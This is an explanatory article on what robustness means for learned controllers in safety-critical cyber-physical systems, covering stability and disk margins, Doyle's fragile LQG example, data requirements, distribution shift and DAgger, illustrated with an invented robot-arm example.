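# What "Robustness" Means for Learned Controllers in Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems

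## What does it mean to call a learned controller robust?

A learned controller is a program that drives a physical machine and that engineers obtain from data instead of deriving by hand. Many times a second, it reads measurements and computes an action. The machine and its software form a cyber-physical system, in which software senses and acts on a physical process, so a software error has physical effects. Where such an error can injure someone or wreck equipment, people ask whether the controller is robust, which roughly means whether it keeps working when conditions differ from those its designers had in mind.

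"Robustness" has at least three meanings. Control engineers use it for stability that holds even when the machine differs from the model used in its design. Machine learning researchers use it for performance that persists under conditions outside the training data, and safety engineers use it for a margin between the machine and dangerous states. *Quantifying Robustness* (2025), a paper on neural networks that forecast the behaviour of cyber-physical systems, says that nobody had explicitly defined robustness for such systems or evaluated it comprehensively on real data. That is fair for the word as a whole, but too strong for robustness in the sense of stability, which control theory defines exactly.

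### The feedback loop

A robot arm picks metal parts from a tray and sets them in a fixture, beside a bench where a person works. The arm and its numbers are invented. The plant, or physical system being controlled, is the arm, including its joints and gears, and whatever the gripper holds. The sensors are an angle encoder at each joint and a camera that locates the part. The controller turns their measurements into commands, and the actuators, here electric motors, turn the commands into torque. Disturbances are outside influences that affect the arm's motion, such as a nudge from the worker or a cable that drags on the wrist.

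Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial on the field, describe such a loop with three equations:

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)

yₖ = h(xₖ, vₖ)

uₖ = π(yₖ, rₖ)

Here k counts time steps. The state x holds the positions and speeds of the joints, u is the command, w the disturbance, y the measurement, v the sensor noise, and r the reference, where the arm should go. The function f describes how the arm moves, and h describes how its sensors respond. The controller π is also called a policy. Engineers rarely know f exactly, so they work with a nominal model of it, an equation or a simulator. The command uₖ moves the arm to a new state xₖ₊₁, the sensors measure that state, and π computes the next command from the measurement. A plant and controller connected this way form a closed loop.

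### Ways of learning a controller

In reinforcement learning, the controller improves by trial and error. The designer writes a reward, a formula that scores each state and action, and the training algorithm adjusts π to raise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. For the arm, the formula might add points as the part nears the fixture and deduct points for jerky motion. Policy-gradient methods, a large family, run the current policy, estimate which actions led to high totals, and make those actions more probable. They need no knowledge of f, but they need an enormous number of trials, so engineers commonly train in a simulator and then move the controller to the hardware. Many also vary the simulator's masses and frictions at random so that the policy doesn't depend on one set of values. The training objective is an average over the situations that arose during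 training, and Schoellig and colleagues list the guarantees of reinforcement learning without a model as "none intrinsic".

Imitation learning trains a controller to copy an expert. In behaviour cloning, its simplest form, a person guides the arm through many placements, the software stores pairs of state and action, and a neural network learns to reproduce the action from the state. The expert can also be a program. Model predictive control uses a model to plan several steps ahead under explicit limits on position and force, which can be too slow for the machine's computer. Engineers therefore let it solve many cases in advance and train a network to copy the answers. The network runs fast and in constant time, but its copy is imperfect and can break limits that the original controller satisfied, unless the designers add a margin or correct its output. Schoellig and colleagues count only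 a few such copies on real hardware so far, including controllers for power electronics, robots and production-grade automotive control units.

Data-driven predictive control uses recorded data in place of a model, and needs neither a reward learned by trial nor an expert. Engineers excite the plant with a varied input, record what happens, and stack overlapping stretches of the recording as the columns of a matrix. By Willems' fundamental lemma, the weighted sums of these columns are exactly the trajectories of that length that the system can produce, provided that the system is linear, controllable and constant over time and the input was varied enough. At every step, the controller searches for weights whose early part matches the latest measurements and whose later part reaches the target efficiently and within limits, then applies the first action. Schoellig and colleagues test this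 on a simulated car that must reach a goal, with position as the only measurement. In theory, the controller needs at least 51 recorded samples. On flat ground, where the car is a linear system, a controller with that many samples matches one that has the exact model, while with far fewer the search has no solution. On bumpy ground with noisy sensors, the lemma's assumptions fail, so the controller needs more data, and some error remains however much it gets.

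### Why feedback makes robustness a different problem

Much of the vocabulary of robustness in machine learning comes from classifiers, programs that assign labels to images. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, illustrates the usual definition with handwritten digits. A classifier robustly labels an image as a 2 if it also labels every relevantly similar image as a 2, for instance every image within a small fixed distance in pixel values. The label does not affect which image the classifier receives next.

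This definition does not work for the arm. A controller that issued the same command for all similar measurements could never correct a small error, because that requires responding to a small change in the measurements. The behaviour of the whole loop should stay steady while the command varies.

Errors also accumulate differently. Suppose the arm's controller is slightly wrong at every step, and each mistake adds 0.1 degrees to a joint's deviation from its path. Suppose too that the loop multiplies the existing deviation by a factor a from one step to the next:

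eₖ₊₁ = a·eₖ + 0.1

With a = 0.8, the loop removes a fifth of the deviation at each step, and the deviation levels off at 0.1 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5 degrees. With a = 1.1, the deviation reaches 5.7 degrees after 20 steps and, by calculation, passes 100 degrees before step 50. Both controllers make the same error at each step, so grading their commands one at a time, as one grades a classifier's labels, would give them the same score.

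At every time step, the controller's actions also affect its next input. Once the arm has drifted off the demonstrated path, its sensors report positions that were not in any demonstration, so a cloned policy has no example to copy. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes a slower version of this feedback in social settings. If a hospital uses a model to ration care, some patients may avoid that hospital, and the patient population then differs from the one in the training data. The common remedy is to retrain on the new data, but the retrained model shifts the population again. This cycle has a stable end point only under demanding conditions.

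Feedback is also the main source of robustness in machines. Unlike a classifier, a feedback loop measures its own error and can cancel a disturbance that nobody modelled. *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness*, which compares engineered and living systems, says that negative feedback makes a function insensitive to chosen parameters or disturbances, but that a function can rarely be insensitive to all of them. It also says that optimised systems are often sensitive to specific perturbations. Calling a controller robust is therefore of little use without specifying which changes or disturbances it is robust to.

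### Freiesleben and Grote's definition

The most careful general answer comes from philosophy of science. Freiesleben and Grote define robustness as the relative stability of a target under interventions on a modifier. The target is whatever should hold steady, and the modifier is whatever changes. Two further terms complete the definition: a domain D, the range of changes under consideration, and a tolerance α, the amount by which the target may move. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M if

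d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D,

where d measures the distance between two values of the target, and do(M = m) means that someone sets the modifier to m. For the arm, T could be the placement error, M the weight of the part, D the range from 0 to 3 kg, and α one millimetre. The arm is robust in this sense if no weight in the range would change its placement error by more than a millimetre. Nobody has to try every weight. The definition concerns what would happen if someone did.

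Every value in the domain counts equally. If the arm fails only at 2.7 kg, it is not robust over the range, even if parts of that weight are rare. Freiesleben and Grote use this requirement to distinguish robustness from uncertainty estimates, which weight each case by its probability and can look reassuring when the one disastrous case is rare. They also reject the idea of a universal domain, because every model performs worse under some conditions.

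The definition needs adjusting for machines, because Freiesleben and Grote wrote it for supervised learning, where a model learns to predict labels from examples. It compares performance with its own starting point, so an arm that misses the fixture by 40 mm with every part counts as robust. Freiesleben and Grote respond that robustness is worth analysing only for a model that already does well under training conditions. For a machine beside a person, it is simpler to include an absolute limit in the target, such as an error below 2 mm.

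The other adjustment is to the modifier, which Freiesleben and Grote require to come before the target in the causal chain. In a control loop, the measurements come after the last action and before the next one, so nobody can vary them independently of the controller. The modifier therefore has to be something outside the loop that a person could set, such as the weight of the part, the friction in a joint, the light in the room, or a push.

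### The four parts of a robustness claim

With these adjustments, a robustness claim has four parts: the property the system keeps, the variation under which it keeps it, the maximum size of that variation, and the strength of the evidence. The property combines the definition's target and tolerance, the variation is its modifier, and the size is the modifier's domain. Evidence is a new part, needed because two suppliers can make the same promise on very different grounds.

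A mathematical proof can give a worst-case guarantee, which covers every variation in a stated set. In the equations above, such a proof assumes that the disturbance w always stays within some bounded set. A probabilistic guarantee is a proof that the property holds with at least a stated probability, under assumptions about the noise or the data. A bound on an average is a weaker kind of guarantee. One common form in reinforcement learning caps the expected total cost of safety violations, but a single run can exceed the cap. A claim of robustness can also rest on tests alone. If the arm completes 300 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence, and this estimate applies to real use only if the trials resemble it.

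A controller that is optimal on average against additive noise can be arbitrarily fragile to other kinds of uncertainty. This result helped to start the field of robust control, as Doyle and Csete (2011) recall in *Architecture, constraints, and behavior*. Robust control optimises for the worst case instead of the average. But a worst-case proof holds only for the set of conditions it assumes, so a proof for parts up to 1.1 kg is of little use in a factory that handles 3 kg parts. Probabilistic guarantees depend just as much on their assumptions. In another example from Schoellig and colleagues, a program learns the shape of a terrain from measurements with a gap in the middle. If its built-in assumptions about the terrain are wrong, it can report narrow error bands around a wrong curve.

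The size of the permitted change also needs care. Hornischer proves that a classifier that tells digits apart cannot keep its label within the same fixed distance of every image it labels. If it did, an image labelled 2 could be changed gradually into a 7, in steps shorter than that distance. Each image would be close enough to the one before to keep the label 2, so the 7 would be labelled 2 as well. The classifier would therefore label either every image a 2 or none. This argument assumes that any realistic image can be changed into any other through realistic images, which is plausible but open to dispute, though a more general theorem in the same paper does not need this assumption. Hornischer also considers letting the permitted distance vary between inputs, but finds this too weak and sees more promise in a probabilistic version. The arm has the same difficulty wherever its behaviour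 must switch. If it brakes when a hand comes within 30 cm, a tiny measurement error at 30 cm can determine whether it brakes, so a claim about braking has to state the distances for which it holds.

Here are three claims about the one arm, again with invented numbers.

| | Stability | Distribution shift | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property kept | After a knock, every joint settles back to its commanded position | The arm sets at least 95 percent of parts within 2 mm of the target | The gripper stays at least 10 cm from the worker's side of the bench |
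| Variation allowed | Weight of the part, which the nominal model puts at 1 kg | Room lighting | Pushes on the arm and errors in measured position |
| Size of variation | 0 to 3 kg | 200 to 1,000 lux, against 500 to 700 lux in training | Pushes up to 40 newtons, errors up to 1 cm |
| Strength of evidence | Worst case: a proof for every weight in the range | Tests only: 600 placements across the range | Probability: a proof for at least 99.9 percent of shifts, if pushes follow an assumed distribution |

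A manufacturer could call the arm robust based on any one column. The stability claim doesn't limit how far the arm swings before it settles, so it might swing across the bench. The lighting claim doesn't cover what happens to one part in twenty. An arm that never moves off its stand satisfies the safety claim but places no parts. The mathematics also differs by column, covering stability margins, kinds of distribution shift, and safe sets respectively.

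Robustness is often confused with reliability and resilience. Reliability, in ordinary engineering use, is how dependably a system does its job over a stated period under stated conditions, whether or not those conditions vary much. Resilience is the ability to maintain critical functions and safety through adverse events, including events outside the designers' fault models, and to recover to a state that *Digital Guardians* (Bagchi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls "just good enough". The definition in *Continuous Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems of Systems* (2025) likewise covers "specified and unspecified disturbances". A robustness claim, by contrast, must list in advance the variations it covers.

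All of these claims take for granted a property that somebody chose, and that choice can be wrong. If a technician enters the fixture's coordinates 3 cm off, the arm will put parts in the wrong place whatever the weight or lighting, and a test against the entered coordinates will not detect the error. Sometimes the fault is that an output stays the same when it should change. Freiesleben and Grote cite saliency maps, which are pictures meant to show which parts of an image a model relied on. Some of these maps hardly change when the model changes, which makes them poor explanations of it. A gripper that closes with the same force on any object has very robust force control, which is a defect if a hand gets between its fingers.

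## How much can the machine differ from its model before control becomes unstable?

A loop is stable if the machine settles back to where it should be after a small knock. In the earlier one-joint model, each step multiplies the deviation by a factor a. The deviation dies out if a is between −1 and 1, and grows without limit if a is below −1 or above 1. If a is negative, the joint overshoots, so the deviation changes sign at every step. A whole arm has many positions and speeds, so a matrix replaces a. The loop is then stable if all the matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it scales particular combinations of those positions and speeds, have magnitude below 1. Engineers call these eigenvalues the poles of the loop. In a continuous-time model, the poles must have negative real parts.

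This test covers a single plant, but robust stability requires one controller to stabilise every plant in a stated set around the nominal model. A stability margin measures how large that set can be.

### Errors in strength and timing

Suppose that the arm's controller commands a correction of half the measured deviation at each step, and that the joint moves g times as far as commanded. The nominal model assumes g = 1. Then

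eₖ₊₁ = eₖ − 0.5·g·eₖ = (1 − 0.5g)·eₖ

and the loop is stable for any g between 0 and 4. If the measurement arrives one step late, the correction uses eₖ₋₁ instead of eₖ. With g = 1 the loop stays stable, and it would even survive a delay of two steps, though not three. But a delay of one step lowers the limit on g from 4 to 2. A joint that is three times as strong as the model predicts does no harm, and neither does a delay of one step. Together they make the loop unstable.

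For more complicated loops, engineers study one frequency at a time. A sine wave that travels once around the loop comes back with a different size and a shift in timing, called its phase. The loop transfer function L(jω) records both for a wave of frequency ω, as a complex number whose magnitude is the change in size and whose angle is the phase. Feedback subtracts the returning signal, so if L = −1 at some frequency, the wave returns exactly as it left and sustains itself. This is the border of instability. If the real plant differs from its model by a complex factor c, the loop reaches the border when

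1 + c·L(jω) = 0 for some ω.

The gain margin is the range of positive real numbers c by which the loop's signal can be multiplied, changing its size but not its phase, while the loop stays stable. The phase margin is the largest phase shift, with no change in size, at which the loop stays stable. A delay of τ seconds shifts a wave of angular frequency ω by ωτ radians, so the phase margin also limits the delay.

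*An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) works through the loop L(s) = 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10). At s = jω with ω = √10, or about 3.16 radians per second, the imaginary part of the denominator vanishes and L = −25/90. The gain can therefore rise by a factor of 90/25 = 3.6 before L reaches −1 and the loop becomes unstable. Lowering the gain never causes instability. The phase margin is 29.1 degrees at 1.78 radians per second, which corresponds to an added delay of about 0.29 seconds.

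### Disk margins

Real plants differ from their models in gain and phase at once. Seiler and colleagues illustrate this with measurements from many hard disk drives. A simple model fits all of them at low frequencies, but at higher ones the drives depart from it in both respects. The disk margin covers such combinations. In its symmetric form, it lets c be any complex number

c = (1 + δ/2) / (1 − δ/2), with |δ| < α,

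where δ is also complex. These numbers fill a disk that contains 1, the nominal value, and that lets the gain rise or fall by the same factor. The disk margin is the largest α for which every c in the disk leaves the loop stable. It has a simple formula:

α_max = 1 / max |S(jω) − 1/2|, with S = 1/(1 + L),

where the maximum runs over all frequencies. S becomes large wherever L comes close to −1, and the margin then becomes small.

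For the example loop, α_max is 0.46. The loop is guaranteed to stay stable for gain factors from 0.63 to 1.59 alone, phase shifts up to 25.8 degrees alone, and any combination inside the disk. These ranges are narrower than the classical margins because the guarantee also covers simultaneous changes in gain and phase. Seiler and colleagues also compute a factor on the edge of the disk that makes the loop unstable, c = 1.128 − 0.483j, which amounts to a gain 23 percent too high combined with a lag of 23 degrees. Without the lag, the gain could be 260 percent too high before the loop became unstable.

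Common design rules ask for a loop to stay stable when the gain doubles or halves and when the phase shifts by 45 degrees. Seiler and colleagues construct a loop that meets both rules. It tolerates gain factors from 0.2 to 2.1 and has a phase margin of 45 degrees, but L passes so close to −1 that a small combined error in gain and phase destabilises the loop. Engineers who tuned controllers by hand with graphs rarely had enough adjustable parameters to produce such a loop. A computer that searches a rich class of controllers can improve both classical margins while making the loop more fragile to combined errors. Neural networks are a very rich class, so classical margins alone are weak evidence that a neural network controller is robust.

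The same problem arises across the channels of a machine with several joints. An engineer who varies one motor's gain at a time can miss an instability that occurs only when two motors both have slight errors. Seiler and colleagues extend the disk margin to cover simultaneous variations in all channels.

### The small-gain argument

Robust control starts from a bound on the model's error. Write the real plant as the nominal plant times 1 + Δ, where Δ is the relative error. The designer doesn't know Δ but knows how large it can be at each frequency. The expression that must not reach zero then splits into two factors:

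1 + (1 + Δ)·L = (1 + L)·(1 + Δ·T), with T = L/(1 + L).

The first factor is never zero, because the nominal loop is stable. The second is zero only if Δ·T = −1, which cannot happen if

|Δ(jω)| · |T(jω)| < 1 at every frequency.

As the error grows from zero to its full size, the poles move continuously. The system can become unstable only if a pole reaches the stability boundary, which would make the expression zero. This condition rules that out as long as Δ is itself stable, so the same controller stabilizes every plant within the bound.

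The model error injects a signal into the loop. The loop returns the signal multiplied by T, and the error multiplies it by Δ again. If the magnitude of TΔ is below 1, the signal shrinks with each pass around the loop, and the sum of all the passes is finite.

In the example loop, |T| has a calculated peak of about 2.06 near 1.9 radians per second, so the relative error there must stay below 49 percent. At 10 radians per second, |T| is only 0.019, so the error could be about fifty times as large as the nominal response. A designer can therefore leave the fast vibrations of an arm's gears out of the model if the controller responds slowly enough. For the same reason, a fixed rule such as 45 degrees of phase margin can be too lenient when a controller acts at frequencies where the model is poor.

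The small-gain condition is exact if the error can have any phase, because some error just at the bound will then destabilise the loop. When the designer knows more about the error, the condition is pessimistic: the example loop stays stable under a pure gain error of up to 260 percent, but the condition guarantees stability only up to 49 percent.

### Doyle's example and the policy that learned it

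In 1978, the control theorist John Doyle published an example showing that a controller that is optimal on average can be fragile. The example uses linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, in which the plant is linear, the noise is Gaussian, and the controller receives noisy measurements of only part of the state. The controller is designed to minimise a long-run average of squared deviations and squared commands. The optimal controller is known exactly. It uses a Kalman filter to estimate the state from past measurements and fixed gains to turn the estimate into a command.

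Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, recast this example as a reinforcement learning problem with the negative of the cost as the reward. The plant has two states, and a sensor measures one of them. With a time step of 0.1 seconds, both poles of the uncontrolled plant are at 1.105, so deviations grow. The optimal controller stabilises the plant only if the plant's gain is between 0.9802 and 1.0007 times its nominal value. A motor that is 0.1 percent too strong would make the loop unstable, as would a phase shift of more than 0.07 degrees.

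Venkataraman and Seiler then used policy search to find a controller with four adjustable parameters and no built-in knowledge of the plant. The search started from 30,000 random settings and improved each with 100 gradient steps. The best policy scored 8.3 percent worse than the optimum and tolerated gains from 0.9633 to 1.0109 and phase shifts up to 0.331 degrees. These margins are somewhat wider than the optimal controller's, but still too small to be useful on real hardware.

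Venkataraman and Seiler idealised the search by solving matrix equations to compute rewards and gradients exactly, instead of estimating them from sampled runs. A shortage of data therefore cannot explain the fragility. With enough samples, a conventional learner's estimates would approach the same values, and it would move towards the same controllers.

The reward doesn't reveal the problem because every training run uses a plant gain of exactly 1, where the policy's cost is close to the minimum. At a gain of 1.02, the deviations grow without bound and the average cost is infinite. Noise in training does not help, because it adds to the state from outside the loop and cannot move the poles of a linear loop, whereas a gain error moves them by multiplying a signal that circulates inside the loop. In Doyle's example, designing for more process noise, the random disturbance acting on the plant,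 shrinks the margins. A heavier penalty on deviations also shrinks them, although a designer might expect it to produce a more careful controller.

A second example, a simplified flexible aircraft, shows how little the reward constrains the margin. Venkataraman and Seiler ran 25 searches and obtained costs between 0.0075 and 0.0085, against an optimum of 0.0072. The disk margins, given as the factor by which the gain can rise or fall, ranged from 1.0131 to 1.31. One policy tolerated a gain error of about 1 percent and another about 30 percent, although their costs differed by at most about 13 percent.

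Venkataraman and Seiler put the model error into the training. During each data collection, they multiply the command by 1 + δ, with δ drawn at random between −b and b, so a policy that works only at a gain of exactly 1 earns a poor reward. For Doyle's example, they tried values of b up to 0.4, with 20 searches at each level. The average disk margin rose with b, but performance on the nominal plant got worse, so b sets a trade-off between performance and robustness. The same happened with the aircraft. Randomised training is also a common response to distribution shift, but here it specifically targets the gain inside the loop. They leave the theory behind it to future work, so training with errors of up to 40 percent does not prove a margin of 40 percent, and someone still has to check the finished controller.

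### How much data a fragile loop demands

Fragility also makes a good controller harder to learn in the first place. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, consider an engineer who records N runs of a plant with unknown parameters and gives the data to a learning algorithm, which returns a linear controller. They ask how much more this controller must cost than one designed with perfect knowledge. For one unknown parameter, their lower bound is

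excess cost ≥ H / (4·N·I).

H measures how sharply the cost rises when a designer uses a slightly wrong value of the parameter. I is the Fisher information, which measures how much one run reveals about the parameter. The bound applies to any algorithm's expected excess cost in the worst case over plants close to the true one. It still holds when a policy uses a longer history of measurements, a common way to cope with a hidden state.

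In their version of Doyle's example, the unknown parameter is the strength of the actuator, and σ sets both the sensor noise variance and the penalty on commands. As σ shrinks, the best possible cost approaches a constant, but H grows as 2048/σ^1.5. Reducing σ by a factor of 100 therefore requires 1,000 times as many runs for the same excess cost. A better sensor makes the learning problem harder because, with little noise and a small penalty on commands, the optimal controller becomes very aggressive and the loop's slowest poles move to about 1 − √σ, barely inside the stable range.

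Hidden states account for much, but not all, of this difficulty. When the controller can measure the full state of the same plant, H grows only as 9/√σ, so reducing σ a hundredfold increases H tenfold. The loop can still be fragile. Classical theory guarantees good margins for optimal controllers with full measurements, but Lee and colleagues point out that this guarantee holds in continuous time. In discrete time, where digital controllers operate, the upper gain margin in their example is less than 2√σ, which is under 2 percent for σ = 0.0001.

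In another of their examples, a number s describes how the sensor combines two states. As s grows, H rises in proportion to s, while the Fisher information falls as 1/s². When s is large, doubling it multiplies the required data by eight but leaves the best achievable cost unchanged. So the choice of sensor can matter more than the choice of learning algorithm.

The bound holds only once N passes a threshold, below which a fixed, cautious controller might do better than a learned one. It also compares only controllers that already stabilise the plant, so it measures the data needed for good performance, not for stability. Lee and colleagues call the Doyle-like example contrived. Where the bound applies, a designer can come within a factor of two of it as the data grow by estimating the parameters and treating the estimates as exact. This method assumes that the model has the right form. If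 the designer fixes another number in the model with an error of ε, an excess cost of order ε²·H remains however much data is collected.

A more cautious approach combines learning with robust control, which designs for a bounded model error. Zhang, Ukil and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Complexity of the Robust LQG Regulator with Coprime Factors Uncertainty*, estimate a model from one recording of length T, bound its error, and design a controller for every plant within the bound. With high probability the controller stabilises the true plant, even one that is unstable without control. The guaranteed gap between its performance and the optimum shrinks as √(log T / T), so halving the gap takes somewhat more than four times the data. Designing as if the estimates were exact eventually needs only twice the data to halve the gap, but in a loop as fragile as Doyle's, a small error in the estimates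 can make the loop unstable.

### Measuring margins without a model

An engineer without a model can measure a margin on the machine itself. Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019) do this in *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* by multiplying the controller's command by a factor or delaying its measurements. They start the machine near its target and see whether it settles. A binary search over a list of factors or delays then finds the largest one at which the machine still settles. The number of experiments grows with the logarithm of the list's length.

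Turchetta and colleagues tested a training algorithm that looks for controllers with both high reward and a large stability margin, and compared it with a conventional version that considers reward alone. They used a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor balances upright by swinging a horizontal arm. They trained five controllers in simulation with each method, then ran each controller five times on the real pendulum. A five-second run counted as stable if the arm stayed within 8 degrees of its target and the rod within 4 degrees during the last second. The rod fell in 80 percent of runs with controllers chosen for reward alone. It fell in 32 percent when training also considered the delay margin, which is how much extra delay the controller can tolerate, and in none when training considered the lower gain margin, which is how far the command can shrink. With 2 grams added to the rod, the first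 two failure rates rose to 100 and 84 percent, and the third stayed at 0.

One controller of each kind was also trained directly on the hardware. With 9 extra grams, the controller trained on reward alone failed every time, and the one trained with the gain margin never did. But with 5 extra grams and added noise, neither failed, and the controller trained on reward alone scored better.

These measurements are estimates without a guarantee. Some controllers that passed the short simulation runs failed in longer ones. The search assumes that a larger delay always brings a stable loop closer to instability. It also varies one quantity at a time, so it can miss the combined errors that a disk margin covers. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that gain and delay margins may not fully describe robustness. Finding the edge of stability also usually requires pushing the machine past it, which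 is acceptable for a small pendulum but not for an exoskeleton with a patient inside.

### Stability against disturbances

The margins so far concern errors in the model. A push on the arm or a burst of sensor noise leaves the plant as it was and disturbs it from outside. The corresponding notion is input-to-state stability, which requires that for every starting state x₀ and every bounded disturbance w,

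|xₖ| ≤ β(|x₀|, k) + γ(max |w|).

Here β shrinks to zero over time, while γ is zero when there is no disturbance and grows with the size of the disturbance. For the joint with a = 0.8, the inequality becomes |eₖ| ≤ 0.8ᵏ·|e₀| + 5·max |w|. With a disturbance of 0.1 degrees per step, the last term is 0.5 degrees, which is where the earlier example levelled off.

In a stable linear loop, a bounded disturbance added to the state has a bounded effect. This is not always true of nonlinear loops. For example, xₖ₊₁ = (0.8 + wₖ)·xₖ converges to zero when wₖ = 0, but a constant disturbance of wₖ = 0.3 makes any nonzero state grow by 10 percent at every step, without limit.

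In a cyber-physical system, the disturbance may also be a lost message or a software fault, which has no natural size in newtons or degrees. Rungger and Tabuada (2013), in *A Notion of Robustness for Cyber-Physical Systems*, solve this by letting the designer assign numbers. An input cost I measures how bad a disturbance is, and an output cost O measures how far the system has departed from its desired behaviour. In their notion, practical input-output dynamical stability, the system must satisfy

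O(t) ≤ max over t′ ≤ t of μ(γ(I(t′)), t − t′) + ρ

at every time t. The function γ converts the cost of a past disturbance into an effect, μ makes that effect fade with the time since it happened, and ρ is a fixed allowance. The inequality guarantees that bounded disturbances have bounded effects and that the effect of an isolated disturbance dies away, apart from the allowance.

Their example is a mobile robot that receives its commands over a wireless link and circles through eight points, each one unit from the next. If a message is lost, the robot applies a command of zero. They assume that the link never loses two messages in a row. A computer constructs the controller on a grid of positions, which gives a bound on how far the robot can stray. A lost message adds at most 1.4 units to the bound, for one step only. The grid adds a constant 0.25, and noise adds an amount proportional to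 its size. For noise of up to 0.02 units, one valid choice of constants gives a bound of 0.45 units in normal operation and 1.85 in the step with a lost message. The robot is robust by this definition, even though the guarantee allows it to stray further in that step than the distance between neighbouring points.

### Neural networks and people

Gain, phase and disk margins are exact for linear loops, because scaling the input to a linear loop scales its response by the same factor. A neural network is not linear, so a loop containing one has no single frequency response L(jω). Engineers can approximate the network by its slope at one operating point and compute margins there, but those margins hold only near that point. The small-gain argument extends to nonlinear loops if engineers can bound how strongly the network amplifies any signal, though such bounds are usually loose.

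The motor's limits alone can make a stability margin valid only for small deviations. Suppose a joint follows eₖ₊₁ = 1.1·eₖ + uₖ with the controller u = −0.6e. Near zero, the deviation halves at every step, and the loop tolerates gains from 0.17 to 3.5 times nominal. But if the motor cannot deliver a command larger than 1, a deviation above 10 grows whatever the controller does, and a margin computed at zero does not reflect this.

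Stability also permits motions that hurt people. In another of their examples, a power converter that should keep its state inside a chosen region, Rungger and Tabuada note that the state may leave that region while disturbances act. For an arm, let p be the gripper's displacement in centimetres and v the distance that a knock still adds per step:

pₖ₊₁ = 0.8·pₖ + vₖ

vₖ₊₁ = 0.8·vₖ

Both poles are at 0.8, so the loop is comfortably stable. But if a knock sets v to 5, the gripper moves to 5, 8, 9.6 and then 10.24 centimetres from its place before it returns, which is far enough to hit a worker's hand 10 centimetres away.

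## What happens when conditions in use differ from training?

A stability margin covers differences between a machine and its model. With a learned controller, other things besides the machine can also change between training and use. Distribution shift is any difference between the situations in training and those in use. Researchers often report a single score for very different kinds of shift.

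### Four kinds of shift

The equations that Schoellig and colleagues use for a control loop help to separate three kinds of shift. A sensor shift changes h, the function that turns the machine's state into measurements, for example when someone bumps the camera above the arm's bench or the afternoon sun reaches the tray. The arm and the parts behave as before, but the images look different. A dynamics shift changes f, the machine's response to commands, for example when grease thickens in the cold or a supplier switches to a heavier alloy. A task shift changes the reference r or the objective J, the total cost or reward that the controller should optimise. For example, the arm may have to pick blue parts instead of red ones.

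A self-induced shift comes from the controller's own actions and can occur without any change in the world, as when a cloned policy drifts off the demonstrated path.

The shifts also need different remedies, since recalibrating the camera corrects a sensor shift but not the effects of a worn gearbox. One event can cause several shifts at once. For example, a heavier part slows the arm and sags in the gripper, so the camera sees the part at an unfamiliar angle.

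### How small errors compound

The standard analysis of self-induced shift is in Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose that a policy π copies an expert π* over a run of T steps, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability, averaged over the run, that π chooses a different action from the expert in the states that the expert visits. A developer can estimate ε from demonstrations kept out of training. The total expected cost J then satisfies

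J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²·ε

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps a mistake can spoil.

If ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, which is 20 seconds of motion at 50 commands per second, then T²ε = 1,000. The total loss over 1,000 steps can never exceed 1,000, so the bound does not rule out failure at every step, even for a policy that agrees with the expert 99.9 percent of the time.

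One such policy makes a wrong move at the first step of every run and copies the expert perfectly in every state that the expert visits later. Its average error is one in a thousand, but if the wrong move knocks the part off the bench, the rest of the run is worthless. Ross and colleagues also cite a milder example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts a sequence and uses each prediction as the input for the next. With the same ε and T, their formula gives about 284 expected mistakes, compared with about one if the program always received the correct previous output.

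Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects demonstrations in the states that the learner itself reaches. The expert first performs the task, and a policy learns from the recording. Then the policy runs, and the expert labels each state it visits with the action that the expert would have taken there. The algorithm adds these labels to the data, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats. Apart from a constant, the bound becomes

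J(π) ≤ J(π*) + u·T·ε′

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and ε′ is the error on the states the learner visits. With u = 1 and ε′ = 0.001, the extra cost is at most 1, compared with at most 1,000 under the earlier bound.

This improvement depends on the expert being able to recover from the learner's mistakes. In the one-joint loop with a = 0.8, the effect of a wrong command soon fades, so u is small. But if the arm drops a glass vial, no expert can undo the mistake. In the worst case, u grows in proportion to T, and the bound is quadratic again. Also, ε′ may well be larger than ε, because a single policy has to match the expert in all the states the learner reaches, including awkward ones.

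The method also takes a lot of expert time. The proof requires a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to u·T, and in each round an expert supplies corrections while an imperfect policy drives the machine. On a production line, this takes up an operator's working time. The expert can keep control for part of each early round to prevent some of the worst mistakes.

### Optimising for the worst distribution

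DAgger changes the training data to match the learner's behaviour. For changes that come from outside the loop, designers can instead change the training objective. Ordinary training minimises the expected cost under the training distribution P. The distributionally robust objective minimises the expected cost under the worst distribution Q within a stated distance ρ of P:

minimise over π: max { E_Q[cost of π] : D(Q, P) ≤ ρ }

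Suppose a fast controller for the arm has a 99 percent chance of incurring a cost of 1 per placement and a 1 percent chance of damaging the part, which incurs a cost of 100. Its expected cost is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99. If we measure the distance between distributions by how much probability moves from one outcome to another, and allow up to 5 percent to move, the worst distribution moves all 5 percent to damage. The expected cost is then 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 100 = 6.94.

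A slower controller with a constant loss of 3 does worse on the training distribution, but does better under the robust objective once ρ exceeds about 1 percent. The designer's choice of ρ therefore largely determines the choice of controller.

The result also depends on which outcomes Q may include. If Q may include an outcome with a cost of 10,000 that never occurred in training, moving 5 percent of the probability to that outcome raises the expected cost to about 502. Other distances limit this effect by measuring how far the conditions themselves move, so a change in a part's weight from 1 kg to 1.1 kg counts as small and a change to 3 kg as large. Because the policy influences which states occur, P should describe conditions outside the control loop, such as the weight of the parts or the lighting.

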